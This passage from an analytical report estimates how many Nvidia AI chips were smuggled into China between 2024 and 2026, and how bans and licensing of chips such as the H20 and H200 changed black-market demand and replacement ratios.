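A million H20s can do about as much arithmetic as 150,000 H100s, but they have the memory bandwidth of nearly 1.2 million. They therefore look like a small amount of computing power when measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), even though they provided a very large amount for inference, which relies heavily on memory bandwidth.

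### How many chips smugglers brought in

CNAS's estimate for 2024 has a median of about 140,000 smuggled chips and a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It comes from a simulation by Grunewald and Fist, who chose a plausible range for each unknown number, drew random values from those ranges many times, and looked at the spread of the results.

Grunewald and Fist's estimate rests mostly on one route, in which many vendors each buy fairly small batches through shell companies. The Wall Street Journal had found about 70 sellers openly advertising controlled chips and verified 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 130 chips a month, which gives about 118,000 chips a year, fairly close to their median. They also gave a 20% chance that a second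 route operated alongside the first, in which a few Asian cloud companies order tens of thousands of chips each and pass most of them on to China.

The estimate depends heavily on how many chips each vendor sells. Grunewald and Fist calculated that the average in news reports was about 200 a year, which is the bottom of their range. At that rate, all 75 vendors together would sell 15,000 chips a year. The higher figures in the estimate assume that vendors sell much more than that. This is reasonable, since journalists found single orders of 2,000 to 4,800 chips, but nobody knows how many vendors handle orders that large.

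Two other figures are close to the median. Grunewald and Fist found 132 listings for controlled chips on Chinese websites. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for those selling servers and 400 for those selling single cards. If every listing had similar stock, the total would be about 100,000 chips. A Chinese start-up founder guessed that the country had more than 100,000 H100s. Neither is strong evidence. Some listings were probably fake, and Grunewald and Fist caution that large deals would not appear on these sites. They also say their simulation probably underestimates how hard smuggling is, because they concentrated on the ways it could succeed.

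The growth since 2023 is much more certain than the total. Even a total of 10,000 chips would be double the upper end of Grunewald and Aird's range for 2023. Deals also grew from tens of chips at a time to hundreds or thousands. The growth surprised researchers. In October 2023, Fist and Grunewald gave even odds that a concerted smuggling effort would bring in more than 12,500 chips in 2024, and that number is less than a tenth of their later median estimate.

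If the median is right and most of the smuggled chips were H100s, they added almost as much raw computing power in 2024 as Nvidia's legal H20 sales did. Allowing for how efficiently each chip works, they added about 60% as much training capacity as the H20s, but only about a seventh as much inference capacity. CNAS's own medians for the smuggled share of all the AI computing power China acquired that year are lower, at 10% for training and 6% for inference, because the total includes Huawei's chips. Some of those Huawei chips may not have existed yet, since CNAS counts the ones Huawei could assemble from parts that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made for it.

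### Who bought them

The best-documented buyers are public bodies, because they publish what they buy. C4ADS (2024), a research group that traces illicit trade, searched more than 100,000 Chinese procurement documents for a New York Times investigation. It found 12 state-affiliated organisations that had bought restricted Nvidia chips since October 2022. Several were on the Entity List for supporting China's military modernisation. The others included large state universities and research laboratories.

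The substitution effect for the listed organisations is close to zero, though perhaps not zero, because a chip sold legally to one Chinese customer can end up with another. CNAS cites a 2022 CSET study that found Chinese military units and defence companies were getting American chips despite the rules against selling to them. Listed companies could also rent chips. Gupta and colleagues cite a Financial Times report that iFlytek and SenseTime, two AI companies under US sanctions, had used A100s through a cloud company called AI-Galaxy.

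An ordinary university, by contrast, could have bought H20s. If it chose smuggled chips instead, it presumably wanted them for training or already had software and servers built around them. C4ADS doesn't say how many chips each organisation bought or what for.

Private companies probably bought most of the chips, but a search like this one cannot find their purchases because they don't publish procurement notices. A company in eastern China ordered the 2,400 H100s, and The New York Times found another order worth $103 million. At $39,000 to $50,000 each, 140,000 chips would have cost between $5 billion and $7 billion, which is a lot for universities and military laboratories to spend through small public tenders. A secret state programme could have spent that much without leaving any record, and CNAS notes that BIS would struggle to detect one. Still, the orders reporters have traced look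 like purchases for commercial training clusters. The order for 2,400 H100s is slightly larger than the cluster of H800s DeepSeek used to train V3.

It is less clear whether the largest technology companies bought smuggled chips. Gupta and colleagues describe a team linked to Tencent that used eight H100s, a chip Nvidia never sold freely in China, for a game-generating model. The team could easily have rented eight chips abroad. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were the H20's biggest customers, and they had far more to lose from a US investigation than a start-up did.

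### Why smuggling grew

CNAS says smuggling became more attractive because controls tightened in October 2023 and because AI companies planned ever larger data centres. It does not try to work out how much each reason mattered, but prices and dates give a little evidence.

Before the ban, an eight-chip H800 server cost about 2 million yuan, according to TechPowerUp's source, or roughly $34,500 per chip. A smuggled H100 at $50,000 would have cost 45% more for the same arithmetic performance and modestly useful faster links. Few companies that could get H800s would have bought one. A year later, the smuggled H100 gave nearly three times as much arithmetic per dollar as the best legal chip. The ban had made smuggled chips the better value for companies that trained models and could buy legally.

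The timing of the H20 glut supports the same conclusion. In 2023, when legal chips took half a year to arrive, small buyers paid double for smuggled A100s. In mid-2024, distributors had plenty of H20s and could deliver them in little over a month, yet reporters found smugglers selling H100s by the thousand. The H100 buyers were not facing a shortage of legal chips, so either they could not buy the H20 legally or it was not good enough for them.

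The AI boom must also have increased demand for smuggled chips, since it turned a surplus of H20s into a shortage without any change in the rules. Even if the H800 had stayed legal, some of its customers would have started looking for faster chips, because by early 2025 smugglers were selling Nvidia's new Blackwell chips, which were much faster than the H100.

Supply grew as well, and the black-market premium suggests that it grew at least as fast as demand. The Shenzhen vendors of 2023 charged a premium of about 100% on an A100. The median premium in CNAS's cases, many of them from 2024, was 30%, and delivery took weeks. If only demand had grown, smugglers could have raised their prices. (The comparison is loose, because the Shenzhen price was for one or two cards and a customer who orders thousands can bargain.)

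Smuggling grew partly because Nvidia made more chips. IFP estimates that customers had installed about 900,000 H100s and H800s by the end of 2023, and that Nvidia made another 2.5 million H100s and H200s in 2024. If smugglers had diverted 5,000 of the chips installed by the end of 2023, the same share of 2024 production would be about 14,000. That would explain the low end of CNAS's range, but for the median to be right, smugglers must also have diverted a share ten times as large.

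In 2023, smuggling was done by entrepreneurs who resold a few cards at a time. By 2024, brokers were working with several distributors and could fill an order for a whole cluster. Smugglers became more capable partly because of the ban on the H800. Brokers build up suppliers and shell companies when they expect customers, and the ban gave them customers with hundreds of millions of dollars to spend. Those networks would remain if a good legal chip came back on sale, so lifting a ban may reduce smuggling by less than imposing it increased it.

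The server prices above help set a rough upper limit on how much of the lost computing power smugglers replaced. A million H20s cost Chinese buyers about 150 billion yuan, which would have bought 600,000 H800s at the 2023 price. Those H800s would have provided 600,000 H100e, while the H20s provided about 150,000 H100e, so the ban deprived these buyers of around 450,000 H100e in 2024. If smuggling rose by 140,000 H100s and the ban caused the whole increase, the replacement ratio was about 0.3. If the boom and the larger supply of H100s would have produced half of the increase anyway, the ratio was about 0.15. Uncertainty about the number of smuggled chips matters more than either assumption. With 10,000 smuggled chips the ratio could not have been much above 0.02, and with 300,000 it could have been as high as 0.7. All of these ratios are probably too high, because Chinese companies would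 have spent more than 150 billion yuan if they could have bought a chip as good as the H800.

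## April to July 2025: the H20 ban and its reversal

On 9 April 2025 the US government stopped Nvidia from selling the H20 to China without a licence, and in mid-July it said that sales could resume. The Financial Times traced more than $1 billion of smuggled chips bought by Chinese buyers in those three months. The chips were worth about an eighth of what Nvidia expected to earn from the H20s it could not sell, and had a little under half of their raw computing power. The ban probably caused only some of these purchases, so both fractions probably overstate its effect on smuggling.

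The H20 ban and its reversal are still the closest the controls have come to an experiment. In April 2025 the government banned one popular chip without changing the older limits, then reversed the ban three months later. The October 2023 rule, by contrast, changed the limits for many chips at once during a worldwide shortage.

### What the ban removed

The new requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two, according to a filing by Nvidia (2025). The government said it was worried the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and on 14 April it told Nvidia that the requirement would last for the "indefinite future". Because the requirement covered memory and links, Nvidia could not get round it by reducing the chip's computing speed again. The requirement also covered AMD's MI308, a similar chip, Fortune (2025)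 reported.

Between 27 January and the ban, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s. It was unable to ship another $2.5 billion before its quarter ended on 27 April, and it forecast a loss of about $8.0 billion in H20 revenue for the following quarter, which ran to 27 July. Nobody can check that forecast, because the sales never happened, but it is in line with the previous quarter's total of $7.1 billion in shipped and unshipped H20s.

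A smaller figure also circulates, the $4 billion fall in H20 revenue from one quarter to the next that Nvidia reported in its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). This understates the loss because the ban had already cut short H20 sales in the earlier quarter, and because in the later quarter Nvidia sold no H20s to China but about $650 million of them to a customer elsewhere.

### What the Financial Times found

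The investigation came out on 24 July 2025, about a week after Nvidia announced the reversal. The reporters used dozens of sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people who had direct knowledge of the deals, and found distributors in three Chinese provinces selling H100s, H200s and especially B200s. The B200, a Blackwell chip, does roughly 2.5 times as much arithmetic as the H100. Reuters could not independently verify the findings, according to Singh's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs*. Nvidia responded that building data centres from smuggled products made no technical or economic sense, because Nvidia supports only authorised products.

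One seller, a company in Anhui whose name translates as "Gate of the Era", accounted for almost $400 million of the total. At the prices in the report, that is 800 to 900 servers, or about 7,000 B200s.

In late July an eight-chip B200 server cost 3 to 3.5 million yuan, a black-market premium of about 50%. But one distributor said there was no shortage and compared the market to a seafood market.

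The main buyers of the servers were independent data-centre operators, which sold computing to others. Smaller technology, finance and healthcare companies also bought them, as did organisations on the US Entity List. The leading Chinese AI companies, which had been the H20's biggest customers, mostly did not, because those with operations abroad could not buy smuggled chips without breaking US rules or get Nvidia's support for them. If these companies moved to smuggled chips, they probably did so by renting from the data-centre operators.

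Several distributors told the newspaper that black-market sales had "dropped noticeably" once the H20 was allowed again. One said that customers were weighing their options but that some would always want the most advanced chips. If their accounts are accurate, allowing the H20 reduced demand for smuggled chips through the substitution effect.

### Other reasons for a busy spring

The $1 billion covers only the months of the ban. The reporters had no figure for the three months before the ban, so their total cannot show that smuggling rose.

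Even without the H20 ban, the arrival of the B200 would probably have raised sales of smuggled chips. In 2024 a smuggled H100 cost between $39,000 and $50,000. A B200 server cost 3.25 million yuan (about $454,000) and can do as much computation as 20 H100s, so the price was about $23,000 per H100 equivalent. The price of smuggled computing power had roughly halved within a year or so, which gave laboratories that bought smuggled H100s in 2024 good reason to buy B200s in 2025.

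The AI Diffusion Rule is another explanation for the timing of the B200's arrival. The outgoing Biden administration issued the rule in January 2025, and it would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Companies were due to comply from 15 May, but the Trump administration announced on 13 May that it would drop the rule, according to the law firm Steptoe. Anyone buying chips in South-East Asia for resale to China therefore had a reason to get them before the middle of May, which is when large numbers of B200s went on sale in China.

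Messages in a US criminal case show at least one group of sellers doing this. Prosecutors have charged three people connected with the server maker Supermicro, but not the company, with diverting its servers to China. *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* (Gerut, 2026) quotes a message from January 2025, almost three months before the H20 ban, in which one of the accused urges a customer to hurry before 13 May, evidently because of the Diffusion Rule.

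The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that at least $510 million worth of these servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. Servers shipped so soon after 9 April were probably ordered before that date. At a 50% markup, sellers in China would have received about $765 million for them.

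Nobody knows whether these are the same servers the reporters traced, although many of the B200 servers in their investigation were Supermicro products. If most are the same, buyers or brokers had committed to much of the $1 billion before the ban. If most are different, smuggling during the ban totaled well over $1 billion. Either way, the scheme had been running since 2024, so the H20 ban did not create it.

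Trade figures also show a rush to buy that began before the ban. Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of GPUs in the first four months of 2025, more than in the whole of 2024, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia in March were 366% higher than a year earlier, and linked the increase to the Diffusion Rule. Many of these chips were for real data centres in Malaysia, so the figures are better evidence of when people were buying than of how much they smuggled.

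Even after the US government dropped the Diffusion Rule, buyers expected new controls on South-East Asia. The government was discussing restrictions on Thailand and other countries, and people involved in the trade told the reporters that this had added to the rush. Buyers who expect a route to close buy early whether or not they have a legal alternative.

Without evidence of the founders' motives, Gate of the Era's history fits either account. Its owners registered it in February, two months before the ban. People were already speculating that Trump would stop H20 sales, so the founders may have been preparing for customers who were about to lose their legal chip. They may equally have seen that the B200 would sell well.

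Prices are more informative, and they suggest that former H20 customers did not overwhelm the black market. In mid-May a B200 server cost more than 4 million yuan, which was at least 85% above the US price if that price stayed the same over the summer. By late July the black-market premium was about 50%. A wave of new customers should have pushed the premium up, so supply must have been growing faster than demand. Demand may still have grown, and without the ban prices might have fallen further. The ban's reversal could also account for part of the fall, since the July price dates from a week or so after it.

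### The drop in July

The reported fall in B200 sales is better evidence for substitution than the strong spring sales before it. The B200 was still new in late July and was getting cheaper, so under most other explanations for the spring sales, they would have kept growing. The distributors thought the H20 caused the fall.

However, the evidence is thin. It consists of several sellers' accounts of about a week, without any numbers. Deals in this market tend to happen on the spot, so sellers would notice a change that quickly, but they could hardly tell a lasting fall from a quiet week.

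In the same days, Malaysia also began requiring permits, with immediate effect, for moving high-performance US chips out of or through the country, according to The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments*. This could have reduced sales by interrupting supply. It could also have ended the rush to buy before the rules changed, and sales usually fall after a rush.

A price series could distinguish between these explanations, because an interruption in supply would raise prices while a loss of customers would lower them. The published prices are from mid-May and late July, not the days just before the reversal, so they cannot show which explanation is correct.

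If the distributors were right about the cause, their customers were responding to the promise of legal H20s. The US government only began reviewing H20 licences in late July, and by 27 August Nvidia had shipped no chips under them. Some buyers of smuggled B200s evidently thought the H20 was good enough to wait for, as the substitution effect requires. But they may have had other motives for waiting. A data-centre operator about to pay a 50% premium would worry that a large supply of legal H20s would lower the rent it could charge, even if it had no interest in buying them.

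Buyers who were waiting for legal H20s could still return to the black market. Beijing soon discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether black-market sales recovered when the legal chips did not arrive.

### Epoch AI's estimate for the whole period

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power and other trends in AI, estimates in the same April 2026 report that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

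The estimate combines two methods. The first starts from chips that went missing outside China. Epoch AI listed the cases in indictments and news investigations, which add up to about 280,000 H100e. It then reduced this total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that between 10% and 80% of smuggling is detected, with a median of 25%. This method gives about 530,000 H100e.

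The second method multiplies the number of sellers inside China by the number of chips each one sells, as CNAS did for 2024, and adds an estimate for companies that arrange their own smuggling. This gives about 700,000 chips. The final figure is an average of the two methods that gives more weight to the first.

The two results are reassuringly close, but each depends on a guess about what nobody has seen. The first also depends heavily on two cases, the Supermicro case and the chips apparently missing from a Singaporean cloud company, which make up almost nine-tenths of the documented total. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of the missing chips went to China.

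Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a September 2026 analysis of customs records, which found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap on this one route makes a total of several hundred thousand H100e more plausible, but it covers two years, so it cannot show what happened during the ban.

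By these estimates, smuggled computing power grew from 159,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, while the number of smuggled chips grew only from 169,000 to 280,000. More of the growth in computing power came from smugglers switching to Blackwell chips than from smuggling more chips.

Part of the rise in smuggling that this estimate shows during the ban comes from an assumption Epoch AI based on press reporting, so the estimate does not independently confirm the rise. For most of the period, Epoch AI assumed that a seller handles between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. For April to July 2025 it raised the upper end, so that one seller in a hundred could handle 40,000, because the Financial Times had found a seller as large as Gate of the Era. If the lower end stayed the same and the distribution has the usual lognormal shape, that change alone raises the average seller's volume by about 80%.

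It also does not provide a baseline. The quarterly figures for 2024 divide the annual total according to how many H100s Nvidia was making, so the pattern across quarters is also assumed. These figures put the last quarter of 2024 at about 52,000 H100e, slightly above the 44,000 that the newspaper's $1 billion represents. Only the 52,000 includes an allowance for undetected smuggling, so the difference is not evidence that smuggling fell. Nobody has yet measured smuggling before and during the ban in the same way.

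### Working out the replacement ratio

The simplest version of the replacement ratio for the quarter to 27 July 2025 is the $1 billion of smuggled chips divided by the $8 billion of lost H20 sales, or 0.125.

Spending is a poor measure here because a dollar bought far more computing power when spent on smuggled chips than on H20s. Epoch AI calculates that the H20s China imported before the ban cost almost $18 billion and provided about 220,000 H100e. At that rate, $8 billion of H20s would have provided about 98,000 H100e. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion of smuggled chips into about 24,000 chips, 55% of them B200s, providing about 44,000 H100e, or 45% as much as the $8 billion of H20s. The guess about the mix of chips matters little, since $1 billion spent entirely on B200s at late-July prices would also have bought about 44,000 H100e.

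The 98,000 H100e correspond to about 650,000 H20s, but H100e understates how useful the H20 is. The table therefore also applies CNAS's assumptions about the share of its peak speed each chip uses in training and inference, and assumes that the B200 uses about the same share as the H100.

| Measure | Lost H20 sales | Smuggled chips | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $8 billion | $1 billion | 0.13 |
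| Peak arithmetic, in H100s | 98,000 | 44,000 | 0.45 |
| Training capacity, in H100s | 147,000 | 44,000 | 0.30 |
| Inference capacity, in H100s | 650,000 | 44,000 | 0.07 |

Smuggled chips could therefore have replaced a fair part of the lost training capacity but very little of the lost inference capacity, and most customers bought the H20 for inference. The exact inference figure depends on CNAS's rough assumptions, but comparing memory bandwidth gives a similar result. Even if every smuggled chip had twice the memory bandwidth of an H20, 24,000 of them would match 48,000 H20s, or 7% of the number lost.

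The two amounts in the money ratio are also not directly comparable, because the $1 billion is what customers in China paid for complete servers, while the $8 billion is what Nvidia would have received for its chips. At May 2024 server prices, Chinese buyers would have paid about $13.5 billion for 650,000 H20s, and the ratio would be 0.07.

The ratio of 0.45 may be too high, mainly because it attributes all the smuggling to the ban. If half of the smuggled sales would have happened anyway, because of the B200 and the rush to beat new rules, the ratio is 0.22. The ratio also leaves out some of the legal sales lost to the ban. Adding the $2.5 billion of chips that Nvidia could not ship in April to the $8 billion already counted lowers the ratio from 0.45 to 0.34, and including AMD's lost sales would lower it a little more.

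Other biases go the opposite way. Reporters cannot have found every sale, and the Supermicro case suggests they may have missed large ones. Companies received about 370,000 H20s in the ten weeks before the ban, so many did not need replacements straight away. A longer ban would probably have sent more of them to smugglers. Some of the $8 billion may also have come from customers stocking up because they expected a ban. If ordinary demand was closer to $6 billion a quarter, a ratio of 0.45 becomes 0.60.

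The two largest uncertainties are how much smuggling occurred and how much of it the ban caused. The table shows the ratio in H100e under different assumptions about these. The lower row uses a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, which includes undetected smuggling.

| Smuggled in three months | Ban caused a quarter of it | Ban caused half | Ban caused all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44,000 H100e | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
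| 120,000 H100e | 0.31 | 0.61 | 1.2 |

A ratio above 1 would mean that the ban increased the raw computing power reaching China. This is possible because a billion dollars bought 44,000 H100e from smugglers but only about 12,000 from Nvidia in the form of H20s. If the ban had caused $2.2 billion of extra smuggling in the quarter, China would have gained as much raw computing power as it lost, even with buyers moving only slightly more than a quarter of their H20 money to the black market. China would still have been far short of inference capacity.

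That outcome is unlikely for these three months, because it requires both a high estimate of smuggling and a ban that caused nearly all of it. A ratio between 0.1 and 0.6 is easier to defend. The lower half of that range seems more likely, because the H20's largest customers mostly stayed out of the black market and much of the smuggling was under way before April. That lower half overlaps with the range of 0.15 to 0.3 that the median smuggling estimate gives for the loss of the H800 in 2024.

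If smugglers replaced 20% of the 98,000 H100e that the ban blocked, or about 20,000, the ban reduced the computing power shipped to China by about 78,000 H100e in the quarter. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies have about 2.8 million H100e available in total, so the loss was roughly 3%. Over a full year at the same rate, the loss would have been about 11%.

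Chinese companies probably lost less computing power than the fall in shipments suggests, since they had other sources. By ChinaTalk's estimate, most of their computing power came from domestic chips and remote access. Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power. Fortune (2025) cited a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, to build models on Nvidia chips in data centres there. Alibaba's cloud business opened its third Malaysian data centre that July (TrendForce, 2025). A company that lost access to H20s could rent better chips abroad, generally within US rules, without buying smuggled ones.

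## August 2025 to December 2026: sales permitted, few chips delivered

Between August 2025 and December 2026, the US government nearly always allowed Chinese companies to buy some Nvidia AI chip, but very few chips arrived. The Chinese government blocked most of them, and Nvidia had almost none of the last permitted model to sell. Over the same period, the price of a smuggled top-end server rose from about 1.5 times its US price to five or six times. The lack of legal chips probably contributed to that rise, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because legal sales had already been close to zero for about nine months when the rise began.

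### Beijing turns away the H20

Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, but at the end of that month China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Asia News Network's *Demand for Nvidia's H20 chip lacklustre in China* (2025), an article from the state-owned China Daily, quotes a distributor's regional manager who said that large companies had become reluctant to buy after the summons. An engineer at a Chinese internet company said that even if H20s were available, "we are not that eager to buy."

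A state newspaper had its own reasons to call the H20 unwanted, but Nvidia did not expect many sales either. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia left China out of its revenue forecast that August, although its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the country a $50 billion opportunity. Nvidia sold $60 million of H20s under the August licences, or about 5,000 chips at early 2025 prices. Before the ban, it had expected to sell about 650,000 in a single quarter.

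In September the regulator went further and told companies including Alibaba to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Several of them had planned to buy tens of thousands. Axios' *Nvidia shares fall on report of growing pushback from China* (2025) describes a wider order that barred the biggest technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips. The difference had little practical effect because hardly any H20s were arriving.

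### The H200: approved in Washington, held at customs

In December 2025 President Trump approved sales of the H200 to China in return for 25% of the proceeds. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 and has more and faster memory, so it could compete with smuggled chips for training, unlike any chip Nvidia had sold to China since 2023.

The case-by-case review that BIS introduced in January 2026 covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,800, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell data-centre chips do not. A laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they go to China. Bringing them into the country also lets the government collect its 25% as an import tariff, since the US constitution forbids taxes on exports. The computing power that Nvidia ships to China under the rule cannot exceed half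 of what it ships to American customers. CNAS estimated that this cap would allow about 900,000 H200s.

Chinese buyers already had some H200s. LexisNexis' *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia's powerful H200 AI chips* gives the results of a Reuters review of more than 100 tenders and academic papers. Dozens of universities and research institutes had bought H200s or tried to, usually no more than one eight-chip server. The Chinese military's Air Force Medical University wanted eight chips to train a model for medical and biosurveillance research. A few projects were much larger. A company owned by a county government in Jiangsu sought 48 servers, and one in Hubei planned to install 128 for the state telecoms operator China Unicom.

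Some of these buyers, such as the military university, would be very unlikely to get a licence under the January rule, but others, such as the civilian universities, could have been ordinary Nvidia customers.

Beijing told technology companies to pause their H200 purchases, and Chinese customs officers held the chips at the border. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market*, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that buyers with an "urgent need" then began asking resellers for smuggled H200s. An eight-chip server cost about $330,000, 50% more than the price Nvidia had set for China.

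Here the legal and smuggled chips were the same product, so quality could not explain why anyone preferred smuggled ones. Some companies that wanted to buy legally but lost the chance enquired on the black market, as the substitution effect predicts, but nobody has reported how many enquiries led to purchases. The price is no sign of a rush to buy smuggled chips either. The Hubei project had a budget of 307 million yuan in October 2025, or 2.4 million yuan (about $340,000) for each of its 128 servers. If most of the budget was for the servers, smuggled H200s cost about the same before Beijing's decision as after it.

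Beijing's order also made smuggling harder. Chinese customs officers were now looking for the same chips that smugglers were bringing in, and Tom's Hardware reports that supplies became patchy as a result. Chinese companies had previously taken little legal risk at home when they bought smuggled chips, but by late 2026 the risk had grown, at least for middlemen. An investigation by the Chinese business magazine Caijing, published by 华尔街见闻 as *倒卖B300* (“Reselling B300s”), warns that brokers, payment agents and shippers could face liability in China as accomplices to smuggling.

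Meanwhile, American officials continued to approve sales. BIS licensed 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The total is very close to CNAS's estimate of what the rule would allow, though it includes AMD's chips. Most of the chips never shipped. The released records are labeled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), and they do not confirm any deliveries.

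The first H200s reached China in August 2026, eight months after Trump's announcement. *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (Fadilpasic, 2026) describes the terms as tightly controlled. There is no public count of how many have followed.

### The RTX PRO 5500: millions of orders, almost no cards

Nvidia did not need a licence to sell the RTX PRO 5500. The card has the same number of processing units as the banned RTX 5090 and 52 gigabytes more memory, according to TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration*. Nvidia must therefore have slowed the card's arithmetic to get under the TPP limit of 4,800, so the card has at most about 30% of an H100's computing power.

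Chinese companies ordered millions of them anyway. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered at least three million, at a cost of over $35 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (권, 2026) puts orders from all Chinese companies at more than six million. A data-centre executive cited in TechSpot's *Nvidia chip smugglers are now buying in Europe* (2026) gave a lower total of around two million.

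All three figures are poor measures of demand, because a company that expects to receive a tenth of its order has good reason to order ten times what it needs. Tansun Technology, a company listed in Shenzhen, disclosed a contract for 20,000 cards, which is a firmer sign of interest, but it warned its shareholders that the cards might arrive late or in smaller numbers.

권 reports that Nvidia could make at most three million of the cards for the whole world in 2027, because it was expected to give much of its manufacturing capacity to Rubin, its next generation of data-centre chips. In November, Chinese buyers expected only tens of thousands of cards by early 2027, about 1% of the total, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026). The data-centre executive said that by December Nvidia was telling them it was unlikely to ship any until it had reassessed its business in China.

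Even if 60,000 cards arrived, they would provide at most 18,000 H100e, compared with the 480,000 that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled in 2025. So few legal chips cannot have much effect on the black market, whatever their quality.

| Chip | US position | Main obstacle | Deliveries to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Licensed from August 2025 | Pressure from Beijing | About $60 million under the first licences |
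| RTX Pro 6000D | No licence needed | Price, then Beijing's order of September 2025 | Unknown, and now discontinued |
| H200 | Licensed case by case from January 2026 | Chinese import restrictions | First units in August 2026 |
| RTX PRO 5500 | No licence needed | Nvidia's supply | Commercial shipments planned for early 2027 |

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent them abroad. For training, renting was a better legal option than buying any near-threshold chip, because customers got the best chips at full speed. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this remote access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

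Two changes in late 2026 restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips. Downing reported on 9 November that Nvidia had set a 51% non-Chinese quota for its overseas cloud partners. A week later BIS announced a rule that took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

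Within days of the rule, sellers offered thousands of B300s meant for data centres serving Chinese customers, according to *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026). Data centres in Asia tried to rent their spare capacity to American companies, and rents there dipped. TechSpot reports that renting had become more expensive in China, though part of that increase came before the rule. Prices should diverge like this when a government splits a market and leaves most of the chips on one side and many of the customers on the other.

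The rule could increase or reduce smuggling. Companies that lose access to rented chips may look for smuggled ones, as some would-be H200 buyers did in January. Thousands of unwanted B300s in Asia could also end up with smugglers, adding to supply. But Nvidia reportedly stopped shipping servers to four South-East Asian countries, which would leave fewer chips to divert later. It will take more than a few weeks to see which effect is largest.

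Companies can also rent smuggled chips inside China. Caijing interviewed a former investment banker who had helped to build a private data centre in Guizhou with about 512 H200 servers, 128 H100 servers and 64 B300 servers. The owners rented all of it to one large Chinese internet company. Nvidia could not legally have sold any of those models to China when the project began in 2025. The Financial Times had found that leading technology companies mostly avoided buying smuggled chips, and this case shows how they could rent them instead. If such arrangements are common, the largest legal customers use more smuggled chips than their purchases suggest, and the replacement ratio for a ban could be higher.

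### Huawei as the other legal choice

Every Chinese company could legally buy a domestic chip throughout this period, and Beijing wanted them to. In spring 2026 it blocked imports of the RTX 5090D V2, a gaming card Nvidia had cut down for China, and told China's largest AI companies to stop acquiring Nvidia processors, according to The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA’s RTX 5090D V2 imports*. It pointed them to Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker.

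How well Huawei's chips can replace smuggled ones depends on what the buyer uses them for. According to Tom's Hardware, the Chinese government claims that domestic chips now match the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, but no Chinese chip matches the H200. If the government is right, a company that wanted H20s for inference could buy from Huawei instead of from smugglers. A company that trained large models had no comparable Chinese alternative.

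Software remains a handicap for Chinese chips. Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese telecoms industry association, told China Daily that Huawei's Ascend chips can rival the H20 technically but do not suit large language models as universally as Nvidia's CUDA platform does. Xiang also thought security worries and the 15% fee could push developers to adapt their software to Chinese chips. That would weaken demand for Nvidia's chips, including smuggled ones.

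Quantity may be the larger problem. CNAS averaged estimates of Huawei's 2026 production and put it at the equivalent of about 390,000 H200s, less than half the number of chips BIS licensed in six months. The chairman of Biren, a Chinese rival of Nvidia, told China Daily in 2025 that domestic production capacity would be crucial.

Some buyers plan to use both Nvidia and Huawei chips. The largest project that Reuters found, in Urumqi, Xinjiang, was to combine more than 8,000 H200s with 4,500 servers of Huawei's 910C chips. A buyer who wants as much computing power as possible would use Huawei chips in addition to smuggled ones, not instead of them.

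### From 1.5 to six times the US price

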